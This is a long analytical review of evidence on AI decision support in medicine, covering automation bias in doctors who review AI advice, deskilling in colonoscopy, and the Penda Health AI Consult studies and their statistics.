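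*AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of combining two AI programs with radiologists to screen for liver cancer. In the best one, radiologists rechecked the images in which the first program had found no lesion and those that the second had judged not to need a recall, where a mistake would mean a missed cancer. This reduced their workload by 54.5% (2,192 of 4,021 images), with fewer false alarms and no meaningful loss of sensitivity.

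Breast screening programmes have tried the opposite division of work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviews schemes in which the AI clears the lowest-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest. The share it cleared ranged from 20% to 70%. In some schemes the AI also recalls the women with the highest scores on its own. Much of this evidence, like the liver study and Sun and colleagues' test, comes from old images, though a large Swedish trial has tested AI-supported screening on real patients.

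This method suits images because an AI that reads them gives a score, and thousands of old images have known answers. A chatbot's conversation with the amlodipine patient has no such score and no set of past cases with known answers. As with the renewals in Utah, the chatbot also can't pass a problem to a clinician if the patient never mentions it.

The doctor also needs some advantage over the computer in the cases she receives. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of early renewal requests to a doctor. If she only reads the same answers the AI had, there is little reason to expect her to judge them much better. Passing her the case makes sense if she can get information the AI lacked, for example by telephoning the patient, looking up last month's blood tests or pressing on the ankles to check for swelling.

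## Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

A doctor who approves an AI's plans protects patients only if she notices the bad ones. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, calls effective human review an assumption that doesn't always hold. Researchers can test this by planting errors in a computer's advice and counting how many the reviewers correct. Doctors have not done well on these tests, although the tests are small and rather artificial. Doctors also ignore good advice, and working with AI may weaken the skills they need to check its advice.

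### Why checking is hard

Suppose the doctor opens the amlodipine patient's case on Monday morning and sees a draft that attributes the swelling to the drug and recommends a lower dose. The draft is well written, and most such drafts are right. She then reads the transcript, and nearly everything in it fits the draft's explanation: the swelling is in both ankles, painless and worse in the evening. The patient also mentioned being "a bit puffed on the stairs", but she put this down to her weight, and the doctor could easily do the same. If the doctor had read the transcript first, she might have thought of heart failure before seeing the draft's simpler explanation.

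Concern about automation bias goes back to aviation, where autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through what they have. Medicine had this problem before chatbots. In one study the paper cites, a computer misread heart tracings as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases. About 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

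Errors are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert for them. If an AI is wrong in one case out of 20, the doctor reads 19 sound drafts for every bad one, and each sound draft gives her a little more reason to skim the next. As the AI improves, the reviewer gets less practice at finding its mistakes.

Omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to notice what is missing, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech. If the AI's questions didn't cover breathlessness, neither the note nor the transcript contains a false statement for the doctor to correct.

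*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to a computer more when its output is harder to verify. This is a particular problem for delayed approval, because the doctor can't ask the patient on the spot to settle a doubt. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study of an AI that made suggestions while the doctor was still taking the history, reports a sign of over-reliance even though the doctor could question the patient.

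Review can work very well in other settings. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That finding is weak evidence of how well a doctor will review an AI's interview, because she has no memory of what the patient said to compare it with, as she would when checking a note of her own consultation.

### The Qazi trial

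The most direct test of whether wrong advice from a language model misleads doctors comes from Pakistan. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

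The researchers offered all the physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received them unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and everyone could also consult ordinary reference sources. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

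| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the effect of a wrong recommendation was probably about twice as large as the difference between them. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, it correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. But the doctors had over 12 minutes for each case and all the facts in front of them, which is more than a doctor working through a queue of approvals can expect.

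The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the lost benefit of right advice with any harm from wrong advice. Goh and colleagues found that American physicians without AI scored 74% on a similar kind of test, almost the same as the group given wrong advice here, but the doctors and cases were different, so the match may be a coincidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

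Doctors were still far from immune to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course and there were no untrained doctors for comparison.

A published reply to the trial rightly points out that wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors too. A family doctor who receives a mistaken eConsult reply from a cardiologist will often follow it, but that is no reason to stop consulting cardiologists. Qazi and colleagues didn't compare the model with a human adviser, so their trial doesn't show whether doctors are more likely to follow wrong advice when it comes from a model.

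The reply proposes that a doctor's trust in an adviser should depend on how accurate the adviser is compared with her, and on whether they make mistakes on different cases. Suppose the AI is wrong about 10 patients in 100 and the doctor, working alone, would be wrong about 20. If her 20 include all of the AI's 10, she would have made the same mistakes herself, so deferring to the AI does patients no extra harm. But if she would have been right about all 10, deferring misses ten chances to correct an error. The accuracy scores are the same in both situations, so to tell them apart, a health service needs the doctor's independent answers and the AI's answers to the same cases.

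The proposal is a sensible rule for choosing an adviser, but it is less useful to a doctor reviewing a single draft. The physicians in Pakistan had presumably learned that ChatGPT-4o is usually right, but the researchers made its advice wrong in half of one group's cases, so a reasonable level of trust in the model would have misled them.

### Draft replies with planted errors

Patients send their doctors a great many written messages, and many American health systems now use AI to draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts, to edit as needed and "send". Four drafts contained serious errors:

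- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-generated drafts and, on average, missed the errors in about two thirds of them. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

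Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the mistake in. Edits are therefore unreliable evidence of careful review for hospitals that count them, because a doctor can improve the tone of a message about stomach viruses and still send it to the parent of a dangerously ill child.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less alert to errors in the other four. Real drafts should contain serious errors much less often than four times in 18, and by the same reasoning doctors would be even less alert to them.

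Like the Qazi trial, the simulation lacks a useful comparison, because no second group of doctors wrote the 18 replies from scratch. A doctor who doesn't know the current vaccine guidance would probably have given outdated advice without the computer too. The doctors may also have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for a reply. But ordinary gaps in a doctor's knowledge don't easily explain the missed blood clot and the missed ketoacidosis.

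Studies of real messages have measured convenience more than safety. In a pilot by Garcia and colleagues that Physician's Weekly describes, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the AI's drafts and spent as long reading and writing messages as before. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, discussed earlier, adds that many clinicians felt less burdened even without consistent time savings. The low rate of use gives some protection, since a draft the doctor ignores can't mislead her, but it doesn't show how many errors reached patients in the drafts doctors used.

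Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the largest recent analysis of AI-drafted replies. Researchers built a tool that compares AI replies with those doctors wrote, and applied it to 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They tested several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

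Comparing drafts with doctors' replies makes those replies the standard, though some were no doubt hurried or wrong. Still, missing context is a worrying fault in a draft. A reply that is correct for most patients with swollen ankles, but ignores last month's note about possible heart failure, will look fine to any doctor who doesn't open the record. Danielle Bitterman studied AI drafts at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. In its *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, she says that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution".

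### Doctors who ignore good advice

A reviewer can also fail by trusting the computer too little. Clinicians wrongly override some prescribing alerts. Distrust may also help explain why reviewers made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better, and why access to GPT-4 helped doctors so little in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a computer's advice even when it would help. Evidence that experts are prone to it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with this software.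 With the AI, less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. Among experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about software meant to improve their performance, and so used it less effectively. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false alarms could be tiring. Alternatively, the less experienced doctors may have overestimated the size of the polyps they found, or the experienced doctors may have had little room to improve. This last explanation fits somewhat poorly with the experienced doctors' lower detection rate before they used the software, but the two groups also had different kinds of patients. The study is consistent with aversion to the software among experts but doesn't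 establish it.

Experience also seems to affect the opposite mistake, accepting wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. If both patterns hold up, a health service that puts senior doctors in charge of approval will catch more bad advice but also reject more good advice. Telling every reviewer to be more sceptical would help the juniors but could lead the seniors to reject even more good advice.

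### Does working with AI weaken the skill?

A study of colonoscopy in Poland started most of the recent argument about deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

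According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the doctors found at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts.

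Detection could have fallen for reasons unrelated to skill, because the study compared two periods with different patients. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking at the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and several other factors. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the difference in sex should have raised detection. An unmeasured difference could still account for some of the fall.

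The fall may also matter less for patients than it appears, because the doctors may mainly have been missing small growths. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients in the first period and 8 in the second. Both numbers are too small to rule out harm.

The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues is the best follow-up so far. It covered 5,013 examinations, and it measured what happened once the AI had gone:

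| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but they saw older patients in the last phase, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that using the AI brought no lasting improvement in the doctors' skills and did not harm them. But the confidence intervals are wide. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

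Mori worked on both studies, and the two may not conflict. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. On this view, the Polish doctors were paying less attention on days without AI but still knew what an adenoma looks like. That would be reassuring if a hospital planned to remove its AI for good, but few do. Doctors might still pay less attention when a hospital's system fails for an afternoon.

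*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, discusses a longer Japanese study. It reports that Okumura and colleagues analysed more than 4,700 examinations over three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in those done without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved both with and without AI. But the study took place at one centre, and its team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors can improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

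*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are, which seems right. None of these studies tested doctors who approve written plans, and spotting a polyp on a moving video is quite different from noticing that a plan for swollen ankles overlooks heart failure.

### Doctors in training

Trainees who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. In *AI made me a better doctor*, an article in The Straits Times (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she uses AI in her practice all the time and worries about what it means for her students. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, made a similar argument in *The Guardian*, according to the Chinese news report *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (凤凰网, 2026). Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out, and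 learn from the embarrassment, but now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

The best experimental support comes from programming. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions that required finding errors in code, a task close to a reviewer's job. But one short task can't show what happens over years of medical training.

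There is also some evidence in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained on colonoscopy with AI later had better quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a box around each polyp plausibly teaches a beginner what to look for, whereas a finished diagnosis gives her much less to practise on.

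Some medical leaders think the worry will pass. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told a conference that he used to fear that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He now says the technology improved until many of those complications no longer required open surgery (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

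The comparison is sound, but it supports a different arrangement from delayed approval. Surgeons could do without the old skill because new tools took over the work that required it. A doctor who approves an AI's plans still needs the old skill every day, because her entire job is to judge whether those plans are right. If AI becomes good enough to make this skill unnecessary, her approval will no longer be needed.

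### Remedies

The simplest proposal is for the doctor to decide before she sees the AI's answer. For the amlodipine patient, she would read the transcript, write down what she thinks is wrong, and only then open the draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends this habit but describes the reasoning behind it as an untested framework. The GPT-4 trial that varied whether the clinician or the AI went first found no clear difference in overall scores, and it used the AI's ordinary advice rather than planted errors. Going first may well protect a doctor from being misled, but none of these studies shows that it does. It would also take up much of the time that delayed approval is supposed to save.

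Showing doctors the AI's reasoning has a worse record. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases on their own, again after seeing a language model's output, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimates are too uncertain to show the size of any effect from the reasoning, but they don't suggest that it helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

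Showing evidence could work better than showing reasoning if it makes the draft easier to check. For example, the screen could put the patient's own words beside each statement in the note, so that "no breathlessness" appeared next to "a bit puffed on the stairs". This is an inference from the finding that people defer more when checking is difficult, and it is not a tested remedy.

Another idea is to show how uncertain the AI is. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial for 50 participants using ChatGPT-5.1. The design combines information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The registration describes a plan, so it doesn't show that the signals work. They can help doctors decide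 which advice to check only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. But if the patient never mentioned her breathlessness, the AI could be wrong about her ankles and still signal high confidence.

Health services could also plant test cases among the real ones. The doctor would occasionally receive a draft with a known error, and the software would tell her whether she had caught it and keep it from reaching a patient. The simulation by Biro and colleagues shows that planted errors can measure a correction rate, which few services know for their own reviewers. It didn't test whether regular planting makes doctors more careful, but there is good reason to hope so, because planting would make mistakes in the drafts less rare and give doctors prompt feedback, which ordinary practice seldom provides.

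Limits on workload may be the most important proposal. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that doctors become less vigilant when their schedules are based on the assumption that the AI was right and their productivity targets count the saved minutes twice. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, 50 cases from Sunday night would take a doctor nearly four hours on Monday. If her employer allows her one hour, she has 72 seconds for each. The argument for a limit is strong, but neither source tested whether capping cases raises the share of errors that doctors catch.

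To counter deskilling, Bajaj and Sakran propose that trainees regularly handle cases without AI, much as the US aviation regulator advises pilots to fly by hand from time to time. This may help trainees, but the Polish study gives reason to doubt that it would help experienced doctors. The doctors in that study were already working without AI on some days, and their detection rate on those days had fallen. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

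## Whether better decisions lead to better health

Catching an error improves a decision but may not change the patient's health, because the illness may clear up by itself or the patient may never take the new tablets. In the stroke trial that compared video with telephone, far better decisions did not visibly improve recovery. The largest test of whether a language model's advice improves patients' health in ordinary primary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi.

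### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. Each officer types her notes into an electronic record, and a program called AI Consult checks them as she works. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in detail.

The program runs whenever the officer types in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and then moves to another part of the record. It sends everything she has entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions cover Kenyan guidelines, local diseases and what Penda's clinics can do, and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average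 in under three seconds.

- Green means no concern, and the officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and she can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A window opens, and she has to acknowledge it before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change anything.

Suppose the amlodipine patient goes to one of these clinics. The officer types "both ankles swollen", lists amlodipine 10 mg and enters a loop diuretic as the treatment. When she leaves the medicines field, the model has all three facts and could flag amlodipine as a possible cause, without anyone having written a rule for this combination. But if the officer heard about the swelling and didn't type it, the model couldn't connect it to the amlodipine.

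Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In the first version, officers had to press a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan, and retracting it was awkward. The green tick also mattered, because without it officers waited in case a warning appeared.

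The hardest part was deciding what deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, got one, but most gaps in the patient's history did not, because the early version raised so many alerts about them that officers would have had to completely change how they wrote notes.

### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. (The group counts in their paper add up to only 39,579, apparently because two digits are swapped in the AI group's count of 20,589. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859, which fits the total.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

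| | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These are the results for March and April, after the officers had a month to get used to the tool. Combining the two columns implies that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. So AI Consult prevented many errors, but most remained. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained an error.

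A bigger worry is that the physicians judged the visits only from the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, because the tool flagged missing details. An officer who had always asked about breathlessness but only began recording it with the tool would seem to have improved. This is most likely to have inflated the 32% for history-taking. Longer notes alone are less likely to make a wrong prescription look right, although they could make a doubtful one look better justified.

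The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

Penda telephoned patients eight days later and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the non-AI group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Patients' reports are also an odd measure of quality. When the physicians judged that the officer had prescribed an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Some patients apparently wanted a medicine they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it.

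OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it, and all but one of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

During the first month, showing officers the tool's warnings hardly changed what they did. Penda could measure this because it also ran AI Consult silently for the other group, recording the warnings those officers would have seen. It tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any field was still red. At first this rate was 35–40% in both groups. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, and there may have been no real reduction.

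Penda's managers had reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good, so they started a campaign to get officers to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others. Managers went through real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each officer saw her left-in-red rate and how it ranked against her peers', which surprised many. Penda also taught officers to type during the visit, since some had been writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

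The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, and barely changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out, which would be the opposite of deskilling. That may be part of the explanation, but officers may also have learned how to write notes that the tool wouldn't mark red.

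The safety reports from these weeks include two deaths, one in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw an officer who didn't have access to the tool. AI Consult was running in the background and recorded several red alerts without displaying them. The other patient was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, whose officer did have access. The tool recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but red alerts didn't always appear on screen this early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

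### The randomised trial

A separate trial with treatment failure as its main measure began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients who came with a new problem and didn't need emergency care.

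Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem, from an inappropriate prescription to death. Two Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). But in the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

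This can happen because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and officers see very different numbers of patients at different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline it was 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the group that happens to have more of them will have more failures, whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

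| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 64 of 4,000 (1.6%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted ratio avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, because one officer with a run of bad results could otherwise distort the total.

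The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, and the adjustment was part of the main analysis. Still, a benefit that appears only after adjustment depends more on the statistical model than a plain difference in rates would. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than the count suggests, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so the 14 estimates are not independent.

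The confidence interval ranges from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to 1 more. A reduction of 5 per 1,000 would be well worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents a patient to run. The trial shows that a large harm is unlikely, but not whether the tool had any benefit.

Short summaries tend to lose the uncertainty about whether the tool reduced treatment failure. The paper's abstract states that the tool failed to do so, which is too strong, since it may well have. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant, which makes an uncertain estimate sound like an actual effect.

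Two features of the trial probably made any benefit look smaller. Nobody gave the officers incentives to use the tool, so the trial lacked the campaign that had halved the left-in-red rate. Some officers in the control group had also presumably used the tool until the week before. If they had learned from it, as Korom and colleagues believe, they still had that knowledge when they worked without it.

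### Better notes, much the same prescriptions

The family physicians also used the notes to grade 2,000 of the visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note. All three differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the measures of what officers actually prescribed and diagnosed hardly moved:

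| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever given antibiotics | 110 of 145 (76%) | 135 of 170 (79%) |
| Malaria drugs given without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Of those, started on treatment | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) |
| Young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) |

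Most of these groups are small. The result for malaria drugs is compatible with anything from a large improvement to a threefold worsening, so it is almost uninformative. The blood-pressure figures are more informative because they come from thousands of adults. If anything, they point to worse results, even though a tool that reads every note should be good at catching a high reading that the officer typed and then forgot.

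One possible explanation for the better plans and unchanged prescriptions is that the tool improved many decisions a little, and the researchers happened to count a few that it didn't improve. Another is that the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The record let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and a physician who reads a thorough plan can't tell whether the officer carried it out. Both explanations are probably partly right.

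Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents a patient, more than the four cents the language model cost. Because antibiotic use among patients with fever was about the same, Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the four cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### A thousand red alerts

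In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the language model's most serious warnings. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of alerts and mostly so in 42.4%, or about 92% together. They rated it neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

The officers followed the tool's advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if all the outright rejections were among them, the officers had followed some of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases, and the physicians evidently thought they should have done more.

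In the experiments with planted errors, doctors accepted too much wrong advice. These officers accepted too little of the advice they were given, though it was nearly always sound. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to Michigan Public, finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. She described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. His fast pulse triggered a yellow alert, which she might easily have left unopened, and it prompted her to check his heart. Through the stethoscope she heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it.

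Some of the "unjustified" responses may have been more reasonable than they looked. An officer who sees five or six patients an hour can't do everything a careful reviewer would like, and patients may refuse a test or be unable to pay for it. In the earlier study, one officer complained that the tool gave her a red alert for prescribing injections even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. But reasons like these are unlikely to explain seven cases in ten.

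If officers act on only part of the tool's advice, the trial tested a weaker treatment than the tool recommended. A hospital that adopts such a tool will also deliver the weaker treatment unless it finds a way to make staff follow the advice in full.

### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

About 94 patients in the control group had a treatment failure. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would still often produce a gap of 10 or 15 failures between two groups of this size, and a gap of more than 27 about one time in 20. Preventing a quarter of the failures would mean about 23 fewer, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

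A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.84 comes from the usual standards, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive. For both groups together, the formula gives:

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed |
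|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 21,600 |
| 2% | 1% | 4,600 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 109,000 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the tool prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes. The size of the trial depends mostly on how rare those outcomes are. A trial that randomises clinicians needs even more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 for this, allowed for dropouts and set a target of 9,000.

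They had planned for the third row, a tool that halves treatment failures. That assumption was the main reason the result was imprecise, because the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 13% in the earlier study. Even if every treatment failure came from such an error, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2% to about 1.7%, and detecting that would require about 85,000 patients before any allowance for clustering. The paper attributes the imprecision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, and the plan had assumed 2%.

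Most treatment errors don't lead to a treatment failure, and many failures have other causes. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure in the trial. The two panels may have used different standards, but most of these errors evidently did no harm that anyone noticed within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. The amlodipine patient illustrates the opposite difficulty. If the officer wrongly gave her a diuretic, she would probably still be taking it on day 14 with her ankles a bit swollen, and might well not count as a failure. The benefit of the right decision would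 come months later.

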